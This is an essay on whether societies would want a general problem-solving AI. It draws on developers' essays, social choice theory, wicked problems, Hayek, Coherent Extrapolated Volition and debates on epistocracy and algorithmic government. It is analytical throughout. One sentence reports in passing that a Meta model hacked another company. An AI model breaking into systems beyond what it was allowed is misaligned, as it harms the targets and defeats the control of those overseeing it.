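# Whether societies want a general problem-solving AI

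## The proposal and the argument that everyone would want it

A general problem-solver is an AI system that can produce working solutions to any kind of problem a society faces, such as a disease, a housing shortage, a border dispute or a polluted river. No one has built such a system, but several leading AI companies describe something close to it as their goal, and they usually add that it would benefit everyone. That claim makes it easy to conclude that everyone would want it.

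That step needs checking because societies already solve problems through conventional institutions (governments, courts, markets, science, international agreements and civic bodies), and a new way of solving them might be better, worse, or better but still unwelcome. So it matters whether a general problem-solving AI would be desirable for everyone, whether people actually want one, and how it compares with the institutions they already have.

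A general problem-solver differs somewhat from a superintelligence, which is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A system could help with many public problems without outperforming the best humans at everything, while a superintelligence could be useless to a town that keeps it out of local affairs. Developers mostly treat the two as the same, assuming that an intelligent enough AI will also be a general problem-solver.

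### Advising, carrying out, deciding

A city may lack clean water because its mains leak, a tannery discharges into the river upstream, the water utility cannot afford a treatment plant, and residents of richer districts buy bottled water and vote against higher charges.

An AI system could advise this city. It would read the sensor logs, the hospital records and the utility's accounts, and recommend that the council reline the worst mains, build the plant and charge heavy users more. The council could ignore all of this advice. The system could instead carry out a plan the council has already picked, by ordering the pipe, scheduling the crews, running the dosing pumps and sending the bills. Or the system itself could decide which district gets clean water first, who pays, and whether the tannery closes and its workers lose their jobs.

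Every resident of a town could want clean water, and most could welcome an AI's help in getting it, without any of them wanting the AI to decide who pays. Evidence that people want a problem solved is therefore not evidence that they want AI to help solve it, and even if they do want its help, that doesn't show they want it to make the decisions.

The roles do overlap. A system that carries out a plan makes many small choices that the plan never mentioned, and a council without the expertise to check its adviser may end up approving whatever it recommends. A lot depends on whether a council that delegates a decision keeps the power to take it back. A council that can overrule the system next week has given up much less control than one that has dismissed its engineers and can no longer run the pumps alone.

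### From a program to a promise

The phrase "general problem-solving" is nearly seventy years old. In *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, Newell and Simon (1958) described a program that they and their colleague J. C. Shaw presented in Paris the next summer as the General Problem Solver, or GPS. In the Paris paper, printed in the magazine *Computers and Automation* (1959), they held that a problem exists whenever someone wants an outcome and does not immediately know how to get it.

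GPS worked on problems that people could state as objects and operators, where an operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. The program compared the object it had with the target object, picked out the most important difference, and searched for an operator that affected it. If the program could not yet apply the operator to the object, making that possible became its next, smaller goal. The three men illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car changes distance. The car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

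They used "general" in a modest sense. They had kept the problem-solving methods separate from the subject matter, so the same methods worked for symbolic logic and for trigonometric identities. Somebody still had to supply the objects, the operators and a ranking of the differences for each new subject. This takes about a page of rules for logic, but for the city it would require somebody to rank sick children against tannery jobs.

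In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine might improve its own design until it far surpassed people. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a critical history by O'Sullivan, traces the talk of recursive self-improvement and of "the last invention" humanity would ever need to make to Good and, before him, John von Neumann. Good added that the machine had to be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control, a condition people tend to leave out when they repeat the phrase. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, turned much the same idea into a two-step company plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

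OpenAI's stated mission, which Vox quoted in September 2023, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning a system with human-level ability in all kinds of tasks) "benefits all of humanity". By 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was promising a fixed climate, a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. The philosophy paper *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes these promises in order to dispute them.

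Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the most detailed promise in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defines intelligence as a general problem-solving capability across diverse domains. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each able to work on a task for days or weeks and to direct experiments and people through a computer. He then asks how the first five to ten years of such AI might affect physical health, mental health, poverty, governance, and work and meaning. He thinks the key discoveries in biology could come at least ten times faster. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20 percent a year, half of it from economic decisions that AI makes possible.

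He is less confident about societies than about biology. He thinks more intelligence obviously helps in inventing technology, whereas an economy involves many human constraints and a lot of intrinsic complexity. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health. He deserves credit for his candour, but the essay's promise is weakest for problems that consist of people disagreeing with each other.

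He mostly has in mind an AI that carries out decisions rather than making them. He does not think governments "will (or should)" hand their economic policy to an AI, even one able to run it, and he says he is not proposing to replace judges. But he does not keep to this distinction consistently. A little further on, he raises the idea of "AI finance ministers and central bankers" and wonders how to get governments to adopt them while respecting self-determination. Later, among several guesses about a world in which human labour has lost its value, he mentions an economy in which AI systems hand out resources to people according to a judgment that ultimately derives from human values. He does not recommend this, but the AI systems would be making decisions on a very large scale.

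### Zuckerberg's alternative

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter Meta published in July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed giving each person a superintelligence that serves that person's own aims. He contrasted this with the plans of others in the industry who, as he described them, would direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole.

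A year later, Zuckerberg made a fuller case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026. The letter argues that people hold opposing values and no technology can align with all of them at once, so any single superintelligence would have to put some values above others and could not be benevolent to everyone. It argues that safety comes from a balance of power between many agents with different owners. He thinks the courts would become unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everyone had one. The letter names no rival, but Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an abundance of jobs* (2026) identifies Amodei and Altman as chief executives whose earlier predictions about jobs he disputes.

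The argument about values is good, but it applies more widely than he suggests. A city council also puts some values above others whenever it sets a water charge. Residents who lose the vote mostly pay anyway because the council has legitimacy, meaning that people have reason to accept its decisions even when they disagree. So a single system isn't ruled out just because it cannot please everybody. But it would need some source of legitimacy, and it isn't obvious that being clever would provide it.

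Giving everyone a personal superintelligence would still leave some decisions to be made collectively. If every resident of a city had one as an advocate, the city would still have to choose where to put its pipes. Zuckerberg's model for making such choices is the checks and balances of democratic government, so conventional institutions would still decide, perhaps with much better-informed citizens. His examples also compare a superintelligence with one owner to superintelligence owned by everyone. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that he skips the case where everyone has access but some have far more computing power than others. That case seems the most likely, since Meta itself plans a free version and an auction for people who want to pay for more.

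Zuckerberg has an interest in the outcome. Advertising to individuals pays for Meta's computing, and Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the letter came days after a Meta model had hacked another company. But Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest too, since they sell AI, and Amodei concedes that AI companies praising the benefits can sound like propagandists. The people building these systems share most of their technical assumptions but disagree about what everyone is supposed to want.

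### The argument in steps

Developers seldom write out the reasoning that leads from "it solves problems" to "everyone would want it". Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Every society has problems.
2. Every society would rather have its problems solved than not.
3. A general problem-solver would solve them, and would do so as the society would wish.
4. The cost and danger of building and running it are acceptable.
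5. So every society would want a general problem-solver.

Amodei comes closest to asserting the conclusion. He allows that some people may not find his vision desirable, since it carries values and political choices that not everyone shares, but he finds something "overdetermined" about it, as if most attempts to imagine a good world led to roughly the same one. He supports this with intuitions that few people would reject, such as that children should not die of preventable diseases. These intuitions strongly support premise 2 but give premise 3 much less support, because people who agree that children should be saved still disagree about who should pay for clean water.

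Hardly anyone will deny premises 1 and 2 while they stay vague, and surveys can record what people want fixed. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one choice, is better suited to the question of whether "the society" has a single preference when the tannery owner and the sick child's parents both have a say.

Premise 3 makes two claims. The first, that the solutions would work, is a claim about what keeps problems unsolved now. If the city already knows how to clean its water but lacks the money, then money is the binding constraint, meaning that more of any other input won't help without it, and better advice won't make the water cleaner. The best evidence on this is the historical record of how institutions solved past problems, along with experiments that compare AI systems with human decision-makers on smaller tasks. The second claim, that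 the solutions would be *as the society would wish*, is about values and legitimacy. Theory matters again here, and researchers can survey people about which decisions they would let an AI make.

Assessing premise 4 requires a way to weigh large benefits against a chance of disaster, and evidence of how much risk people are willing to accept. One can check the conclusion directly by asking people and by watching what governments, users and voters do.

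Someone could also accept all four premises and still not want the system, because whether people want something depends on the alternatives. A city might reasonably prefer to get clean water somewhat later from its own engineers and an elected council than sooner from a machine. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the general problem-solver is better than the alternatives on everything people care about, including how problems get solved. It also moves from what societies want to what individuals want, though a society can want something that many of its members dread.

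### What counts as wanting it

Stated demand is what people say they want when asked. Revealed demand is what people, firms and states show they want by what they use, buy, build or vote for. The two can conflict, and Amodei expects them to. He worries that some people will opt out of AI's benefits, but he is reassured by history because, he writes, denouncing technology is popular but most people adopt it in the end.

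He adds that the pattern holds when individuals choose whether to adopt a technology. But the technologies that opposition has held back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. A general problem-solver that runs a city's water is much more like a power station than a phone, because no household can install it or opt out of it alone. So even widespread chatbot use is weak evidence that people would collectively choose such a system.

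Both kinds of evidence have faults. People answering a survey about a machine that does not exist may be guessing, or may not care. Romero (2023), in *Do You Want Artificial General Intelligence?*, tells readers who do not want AGI, or do not really care, that they are in the majority, but refusal and indifference are different answers and a government should respond to them differently. Conduct misleads in another way. Residents who buy bottled water show that they want clean water and that the tap has failed them, not that they prefer bottles to a working main. Similarly, a firm that adopts an AI system because its competitors have done so shows mainly that it does not want to fall behind.

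People can also confuse wanting a system if it were safe with wanting it built now. Amodei's essay describes a world in which everything goes right, so a reader who longs for that world learns only that they would want the system if it were safe. (He has since written a companion essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.) Whether to build the system this year, with this year's methods and safeguards, depends on premise 4.

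*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* addresses the "now" question. Some enthusiasts would speed up AI development despite its demands on energy and water, in the hope that a superintelligence will then repair the climate. The paper replies that the reasons for thinking such a system is close are too weak to justify taking substantial risks to build it. The part of this argument that rests on the shortcomings of AI systems up to about 2024 is now dated. The paper also argues that people who promise that superhuman ability will end poverty or warming rarely explain how it would do so, and this point has held up better.

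Talking about AI as inevitable obscures the distinction. Amodei writes that the basic development of AI seems inevitable unless the risks derail it, and O'Sullivan objects that people who accept this stop asking whether anyone should build it at all. O'Sullivan also charges that such talk serves the companies' power and profit, but this would not make any of the five steps false even if it were true. The first objection still holds, and at least one developer has taken it seriously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked in 2023 how much permission AI developers need from society before they irrevocably change it. Vox presented his question alongside a poll in which most respondents wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. A respondent can consistently want a safe machine that cures diseases and oppose building one this decade.

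## Whether a society's problems can be stated and handed over

Before anyone can hand a problem to a solver, someone has to say what the problem is and what would count as solving it. One person can usually do this for themselves. The argument that everyone would want a general problem-solver assumes that a society can do it too, and so that a society has wishes as a whole.

### A vote that goes in a circle

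An imaginary town of 30,000 voters has too few homes, and its council can afford only one policy. It can build on land the town owns, subsidise rents out of local taxes, or reduce demand by banning second homes and holiday lets. The voters fall into three groups of 10,000.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young renters | Build | Subsidise | Restrict |
| Tenants of an old estate | Subsidise | Restrict | Build |
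| Homeowners | Restrict | Build | Subsidise |

Each of these rankings is reasonable. The renters want more homes and would settle for help with the rent. The estate tenants put building last because they expect the council to knock down their estate to make room. The homeowners would rather lose the holidaymakers than have new blocks, and would rather have new blocks than a tax rise.

If the town votes on the policies two at a time, each winner gets 20,000 votes to the loser's 10,000. Build beats subsidise with the support of the renters and the homeowners, and subsidise beats restrict with the support of the renters and the estate tenants. Yet restrict beats build, because the estate tenants and the homeowners both prefer it. So whichever policy the council picks, two thirds of the voters would prefer the same alternative.

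The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses it to introduce the subject. Every voter is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when their votes are combined. The order of voting then decides the result. If the council votes on build against subsidise and then puts the winner against restrict, restrict wins. If it starts with subsidise against restrict, build wins, and if it starts with restrict against build, subsidise wins. An AI system told to find out what the town prefers by holding a series of such votes would therefore choose the policy by choosing the order.

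### What Arrow proved and what he left open

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked, while still a graduate student, whether any other way of counting would do better. He considered every procedure that takes each person's ranking of the options and turns these into one ranking for the society, with ties allowed. He wanted the procedure to meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people turn out to have (unrestricted domain).
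- It always produces a ranking and never a circle (social ordering).
- If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the society's ranking agrees (weak Pareto).
- There is no single person whose strict preferences the society's ranking always follows (non-dictatorship).
- How the society ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

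Arrow proved that with at least two people and three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions. His proof depends only on how a procedure turns individual rankings into a collective one, so it applies equally to a committee, a ballot-counting machine and a superintelligence. More computing power doesn't help, because the conditions are logically incompatible.

The theorem rules out only a procedure that meets all five conditions for every possible set of rankings, which is less than people often suppose. A town can still make a good decision about housing, and majority voting works fine between two options. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Other theorists reply that nobody should insist on all five conditions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice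 Theory*, most of the field has moved past the pessimistic early readings and now studies the trade-offs.

Majority voting can still produce a ranking if people's own rankings are less varied. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as the number of homes to build, and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such voters always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. The rankings in the table don't fit on any such line, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* for Condorcet's identical pattern, but they come close. If the council convinces the estate tenants that their estate will stay, the tenants may move build up to second place. Build would then beat each of the other policies by 20,000 to 10,000, which would remove the circle.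 The encyclopedia cites a 2013 study in which discussion sometimes brought real groups' preferences closer to this kind of order. This is probably the most encouraging finding in social choice theory for a general problem-solver, since an adviser that gave 10,000 people one accurate fact could make a collective choice possible.

Another way out is to give up the independence condition, as a Borda count does. Each voter gives two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a last. In the town as described, every policy gets 30,000 points, so all three tie. If there are instead 12,000 renters and 9,000 voters in each of the other groups, majority voting still produces a cycle, but build wins on points, with 33,000 against 30,000 for subsidise and 27,000 for restrict. However, the estate tenants can now gain by lying. If they claim to prefer restrict to subsidise, restrict wins with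 36,000 points, and they get their second choice instead of their last. Nobody has changed their ranking of restrict against build, yet the town's ranking of the two has flipped, which the independence condition forbids. A solver that relied on points would have to work out who was telling the truth.

A third possibility is to collect more than rankings. Rankings alone can't even show whether a transfer takes from the rich to give to the poor or does the reverse. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Peter and Paul each want more for themselves, so their preferences look the same whichever of them is rich. An AI system that talked to every resident for hours might estimate how strong each person's preferences are. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, though later theorists, notably Amartya Sen, have worked out what becomes possible if such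 comparisons do make sense. The solver would still need a way to weigh different losses against each other, such as how many spoiled views are as bad as one eviction.

Arrow described his conditions as value judgments. Somebody has to choose which to give up, and a town that leaves this choice to the solver lets it make an important decision before it examines any houses.

### Stating the problem already takes a side

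Arrow's procedures start from a list of options. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that most of the difficulty in public policy comes before there is such a list. They contrasted "tame" problems with "wicked" ones, by which they meant tricky rather than evil. Solving an equation and finding checkmate in five moves are tame problems, because it is clear what the task is and whether someone has completed it. They considered nearly all public policy questions wicked, including where to route a freeway and how high to set a tax.

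"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" uses poverty as its main example. If poverty means low income, the remedy depends on what causes low income. The cause might be a weak regional economy, which calls for investment, a lack of skills, which calls for schooling, or poor health, which calls for clinics. Each statement of the problem already favours a kind of solution, so nobody can first agree on the problem and then look neutrally for an answer. The same is true of a town's housing problem. "We have too few homes" points towards building, "rents are too high" towards subsidy, and "too many visitors" towards restriction. A council that asks an AI to solve "the housing shortage" has already leaned towards the renters.

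A person had to set up each new subject for Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver. Rittel and Webber described the same limitation in the optimisation models of their day. They wrote that setting the limits on possible solutions and choosing the measure of performance is the "wicked" part of a problem, and very likely matters more than the search that follows.

They also denied that there is any agreed test of success. Unlike a chess player, a planner can't tell when the problem is solved, and stops when time, money or patience runs out. Suppose a city hires more police to reduce crime. Arrests rise, but so do offences, though slightly more slowly than the economy grows. A critic can point to the offences, while a supporter can point to the arrests and argue that crime would have risen faster without the new officers, or that it is too early to tell.

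Several of the ten properties of wicked problems that Rittel and Webber listed in 1973 describe planners' ignorance. The effects of a policy spread for years in ways nobody can trace, nobody can build a freeway just to see how it works, and nobody can list all the possible solutions. A very capable AI that forecast well and tested plans in simulation would reduce all of these difficulties. Rittel and Webber's claim that the choice between explanations of crime is logically arbitrary also seems too strong, since evidence can bear on whether extra police prevent burglaries. But no forecast can settle whether to judge crime policy by arrests, offences or people's sense of safety.

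People also hand over vague problems all the time. A patient tells a doctor "I feel awful", and the doctor works out what is wrong. An AI system could do something similar by suggesting descriptions of the problem and seeing how people respond. Rittel and Webber themselves favoured treating planning as an argument in which the participants gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution, and a good adviser could help with that. The comparison with a doctor is limited, though, because a single patient mostly wants to get better, while the town's 30,000 residents want different things from the same solution.

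### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Even a town that agreed on its goal would still have to give the solver what its people know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever has the facts needed to run an economy, because they exist only as scattered and often contradictory bits held by separate people. He was responding to Oskar Lange, an economist who defended a form of market socialism.

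Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with humbler knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics lose this knowledge because they combine things that differ in location and quality. He argued that prices get around this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it.

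Part of this argument is weaker against an AI system than against a planning board. Hayek's board had to work from summaries because it couldn't read everything. A system that reads every sensor log, property listing and repair request may not need them. Hayek granted that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the solution that prices produce, and a superintelligence would be a better candidate for that mind than any ministry.

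His argument holds up better where the knowledge depends on people's own choices. He wrote that only individuals know how much their various ends matter to them, and that others can use a person's local knowledge only if that person makes the decision or actively cooperates. His point can be taken further. A couple may believe they would pay anything for a garden, then see the price and take the flat near work. Before they chose, they didn't know how much the garden mattered to them, and perhaps there was no settled fact to know. A solver might predict the choice, often accurately. But if it assigns them the flat based on that prediction, it loses the best way to find out if it was wrong. People who only answer questions also have reason to exaggerate, as the estate tenants did with their points, because they don't have to pay for what they say they want as a buyer does.

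This supports leaving many decisions with the people they affect, even when a much cleverer system is available. It doesn't prove that the market outcome is right, because a family with no money adds nothing to market demand for homes, however much it needs one. It also isn't an argument against an AI that advises the couple.

### Diseases, conflicts and contests for rank

How much these difficulties matter depends on the problem. Nearly everyone wants diseases cured. With only two options, a cure or no cure, no circle of preferences can arise. Success means that patients recover, and most of the missing knowledge is scientific, which Hayek was willing to leave to experts. Rittel and Webber thought earlier generations of professionals had succeeded at paving streets, piping water and controlling disease largely because people agreed on what was wrong. But people disagree again when someone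 has to decide who gets the first doses.

People can share a goal and still fail to reach it because each of them gains by leaving the effort to others. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* describes climate change and poverty as partly problems of this kind, since solving them means persuading many parties to stop acting in their own short-term interest. A problem-solving AI might design an agreement that more of them would accept, but someone would still have to enforce it.

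Conflicts are harder, because solving a problem for one group creates a problem for another. If two countries claim the same valley, at most one can have sole control of it. Many public problems contain both a shared part and a conflict. In the city with the dirty river, everybody wants clean water, but the tannery's workers don't want the tannery to close. The balance between the two can also change. Rittel and Webber recalled that almost all Americans once regarded full employment and high productivity as good for everyone, but that this agreement weakened as people noticed that the materials entering the economy ended up polluting the air and the rivers.

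When people compete for rank, no AI system can give all of them what they want, however capable it is. Suppose 1,000 teenagers apply for 100 places at the most admired university in the country, and an AI system gives each of them a perfect tutor. They all benefit from learning more, but the university still turns 900 of them away. The university could add places, which would help applicants who wanted the education but not those who wanted to be among the few. Military superiority works the same way, because rival states cannot all have it. An AI system could lower the stakes by making life good for those who lose, or it could help people set up more contests so that more of them win at something. Either would be an improvement, but most people who wanted to come first still would not.

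### Changes that leave nobody worse off

A defender of the general problem-solver can accept all of this and still have a strong reply, which is to restrict the system to Pareto improvements. These are changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The solver then doesn't have to weigh one person's gains against another's losses, and no majority can use it against a minority. The restriction also allows more than it seems to, because a solver can turn many conflicts into improvements for everyone by compensating the losers. Suppose new homes are worth 60 million dollars to the town's renters and cost its homeowners 40 million in lost value and views. If the renters pay the homeowners 50 million, both groups end up 10 million ahead. If the system made society much richer, there would be far more to compensate people with, and much opposition to change comes from people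 who expect to lose without compensation.

Requiring that a deal leave nobody worse off doesn't settle how much should be paid. Any payment between 40 and 60 million makes both groups better off, but they want opposite ends of that range. The rule also needs a starting point. If the tannery has a right to discharge into the river, the residents must pay it to stop. If the residents have a right to a clean river, the tannery must pay them or close. Both deals satisfy the rule, but they assume different answers to who had the right to begin with, which is what the tannery's owner and the sick child's parents disagree about. A solver that took today's holdings as its starting point would protect everything people now have, including what they got by theft.

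The rule also gives everyone a veto. A person who minds being overtaken is worse off whenever a neighbour gets richer, so a few people who care enough about rank could block almost anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result, published by Sen in 1970, that even respecting unanimous wishes can conflict with personal liberty. Sen's example has two men and one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides only about his own reading, the prude leaves the book alone and the other man reads it. Yet both would prefer that the prude read it. A solver that acted on this unanimous preference would give the book to the prude, who would not choose to read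 it, so somebody has to say in advance whether his right to choose comes before that preference.

### Searching for a compromise

Rittel and Webber observed that people never think of most of the possible answers to a policy problem. An AI system could draft and compare thousands of them. In the town, it might propose a combination the council would never have considered: 1,000 homes on a disused rail yard, a legal guarantee for the old estate, rent support funded by selling some of the new homes, and a cap on holiday lets. Each group would get much of what it wanted. Researchers have already tested AI systems that draft compromise statements for divided groups. If many political fights continue only because nobody has found a combination that the groups would accept, a better search would end them.

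But a package is only a fourth option, and somebody can propose a fifth. Suppose the package produces benefits worth 30 million dollars and gives each group 10 million. The renters and the estate tenants can outvote the homeowners and take 15 million each. The homeowners can then offer the renters 20 million and keep 10 million for themselves, which both groups prefer. For any way of dividing the money, some majority would do better under another, so the vote can cycle again. A fair compromise lasts only if something else stops the bargaining, such as a constitution, a deadline or a shared sense of decency. The solver could also stop it, but then the solver would be deciding how to divide the money.

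It also matters who takes part. A compromise among a town's present residents may ignore people who left because they couldn't afford to live there, though they too have an interest in new homes. A search that settles midway between people's demands also rewards whoever starts with the most extreme one.

### What people would want if they knew more

In the most ambitious reply, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wish we were. It would act on that instead of on people's present wishes. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, which is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his volition, meaning what he would choose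 if he knew the facts.

Yudkowsky's system would do much more than correct people's factual mistakes. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wishes to be a person without hatred, the system extrapolates a Fred who has become that person, and doesn't count the wish to kill. It also models how people would influence one another if they had "grown up farther together". It then looks for coherence, or strong agreement, among these extrapolated wishes. The strength and clarity of a preference matter as well as the number of people who share it, so a muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. The system should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, it should fail visibly and safely instead of guessing.

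The proposal addresses several of the earlier difficulties. The estate tenants' mistaken fear of demolition would no longer count, which would also remove the voting circle. The system wouldn't make the morals of 2004 permanent, and its builders wouldn't have to write down the correct values themselves. Yudkowsky also meant the system as a starting point. It might begin by designing something quite different, or by shutting itself down because people would not want such a system.

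The programmers would still have to make some large choices first. Yudkowsky concedes that they must pick the initial definition of volition, and that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final ones. They would also have to decide whose wishes count and how far to extrapolate them. To let the 10 percent outweigh the 60 percent, they would need a way to compare how strongly different people feel, and Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense.

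No one knows whether people's wishes would converge, either. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief and a modern computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game ends. Learning more may have pulled their wishes further apart. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that the two would have grown up together, and that the system should leave open whatever stays unsettled. But people could easily still want to come first however much they learned and reflected, and they would then still compete for rank.

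Legitimacy is also at issue. Yudkowsky writes that between human beings, it settles the matter if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he thinks different precautions apply to machines. But if a system overrules a homeowner based on what a wiser version of her would want, she has no obvious way to check that it got her right, whereas she could ask for a recount after losing an ordinary vote.

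The programmers must also choose how much agreement the system needs before it acts, and Yudkowsky changed his mind about this within the paper. He first set out cautious rules on agreement, then decided they might not belong in the initial design because they could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. With a low threshold, the system will override people who would still object on reflection, but with a high one, it may find that the town's renters and homeowners really do want different things, and the council will still have to vote.

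## Whether better answers would justify handing over decisions

Suppose the solver finds better answers than the council. Its plan for the water mains costs less, its housing plan leaves fewer families without a home, and even the residents who lose out admit that their own proposals were worse. The claim that a plan is best is still different from the claim that whoever found it may impose it, although it can seem perverse for the council to go on deciding. Philosophers since Plato have argued about how the first claim could justify the second, mostly with wise people in mind rather than machines.

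### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund uses the word "epistocracy" for rule by those who know best. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund (2003) grants that some political outcomes are better than others, that some citizens know better than the rest which ones, and that they would act on this knowledge in good faith. He still denies that these citizens should therefore rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks the would-be expert ruler in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound.

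Expertise alone doesn't justify power. Estlund points out that if whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws, then Catholics would be entitled to rule everyone else if they happened to be right about what the law should be. If they were powerful enough, they alone would judge whether they were right. He proposes instead that expertise justifies power only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to people with a wide range of views that are neither crazy nor vicious, even though many of those views will be mistaken. He doesn't say exactly where that range ends, though the limit determines whose objections count.

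Estlund's test case is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund accepts that education helps people govern well, but graduates may also be disproportionately rich, white or male, with biases that cancel the benefit. Mill's defender can correct for this by giving the extra votes only to a sample of graduates that is representative in those respects. If a doubter then objects that the sample is skewed by religion, the defender can correct for that too. The next doubter suspects that the sample contains too many racists, which nobody can realistically test. The last suspects some distorting trait that no one has thought of. Estlund's example is that the educated might turn out to be sexually frustrated and rule like puritans. Given how privileged groups have ruled in the past, he thinks even this last doubt is reasonable enough to block the extra votes.

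This doubt is easier to have about an AI system than about graduates. Its makers don't fully understand what training has put into it, and they have interests of their own. But researchers can test an AI system in ways they can't test a social class. They can give it the same water dispute ten thousand times, swap the rich district with the poor one, and see if the plan changes. After years of clean results, doubting its forecasts might become as unreasonable as doubting a calculator. More accuracy tests still won't answer a resident who thinks the system gives too little weight to tannery jobs, because she objects to its priorities rather than its forecasts.

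Estlund also discusses Aristotle's observation that the wisest person in a city would usually decide better with the next wisest at the table, which counts against giving power to a tiny elite. But Aristotle made an exception for someone so far ahead that consulting others would do more harm than good, and thought such a person ought to rule. A superintelligence might fit that exception, which should worry defenders of democracy who rely on the wisdom of crowds. Estlund's own objection doesn't rely on the wisdom of crowds, since it is about what people can reasonably dispute.

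The philosopher Mulligan replies that Estlund's standard would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement. This is a serious problem, because reasonable people do object to letting the ignorant vote. Estlund could answer that equal voting at least doesn't require anyone to accept that a neighbour is wiser, though in his 2003 paper he declines to defend equal voting. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund's objection doesn't block every form of expert rule, but he still thinks greater expertise doesn't necessarily justify greater authority.

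*Authority and Expertise* makes a more practical argument. An expert's orders are useful to me only if I can work out what they require more reliably than I can work out the right answer myself. In a society with many outlooks, citizens will often have no reason to obey experts, or will have reason to obey different ones. If two companies sold rival solvers that disagreed about the tannery, the residents could be in this position even if one solver was always right.

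### A right to competent decisions

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines a jury that convicts a defendant without having listened to the trial, another that convicts because of a bizarre conspiracy theory, and a third that convicts because the defendant is a Muslim. He argues that the state shouldn't enforce any of these verdicts, even a correct one. He concludes that people have a right not to have others take their property or liberty, or greatly change their prospects, through incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions. Voters also hold power over people who can't opt out, so he would limit the vote to citizens who can show that they are competent. He concedes that this would be unjust by a standard like Estlund's, but thinks universal suffrage is more unjust.

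*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post recommending the paper, calls Brennan's reply to the expert/boss fallacy the paper's highlight. Brennan replies that he claimed only that incompetent people may not rule, and never that experts may rule because they are experts.

This lets Brennan avoid the fallacy, but it also makes his argument less useful to someone who wants the AI to decide. A patient can refuse an incompetent surgeon without having a right to the best surgeon in the world. Likewise, a town with a competent council doesn't have to replace it just because a machine would do better.

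Brennan's principle does affect how the council should reach its decisions. He describes a physician who gets a prescription from a witch doctor, who reads it in alphabet soup. The physician wrongs the patient even if the drug turns out to be right. A council that guessed how much chromium children can safely drink, when it could have asked a reliable adviser, would be doing something similar. So the principle gives the council a strong reason to consult the solver. As the solver improves, people may also expect more of a competent council, until it needs a very good explanation for overruling the solver.

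### Decisions that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher calls a system of government an algocracy if algorithms organise the information behind its decisions, and so shape what people inside and outside it can do. Officials in such a system might still sign every order, but they can do so without understanding what they are approving. Danaher argues that decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, so legitimacy can suffer even while results improve.

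Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products end up side by side. Workers know that this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. He thinks this rough understanding isn't enough when the state is using force. A taxpayer facing an audit should be able to examine and challenge the factors that singled her out, not just be told that the system is good at catching cheats.

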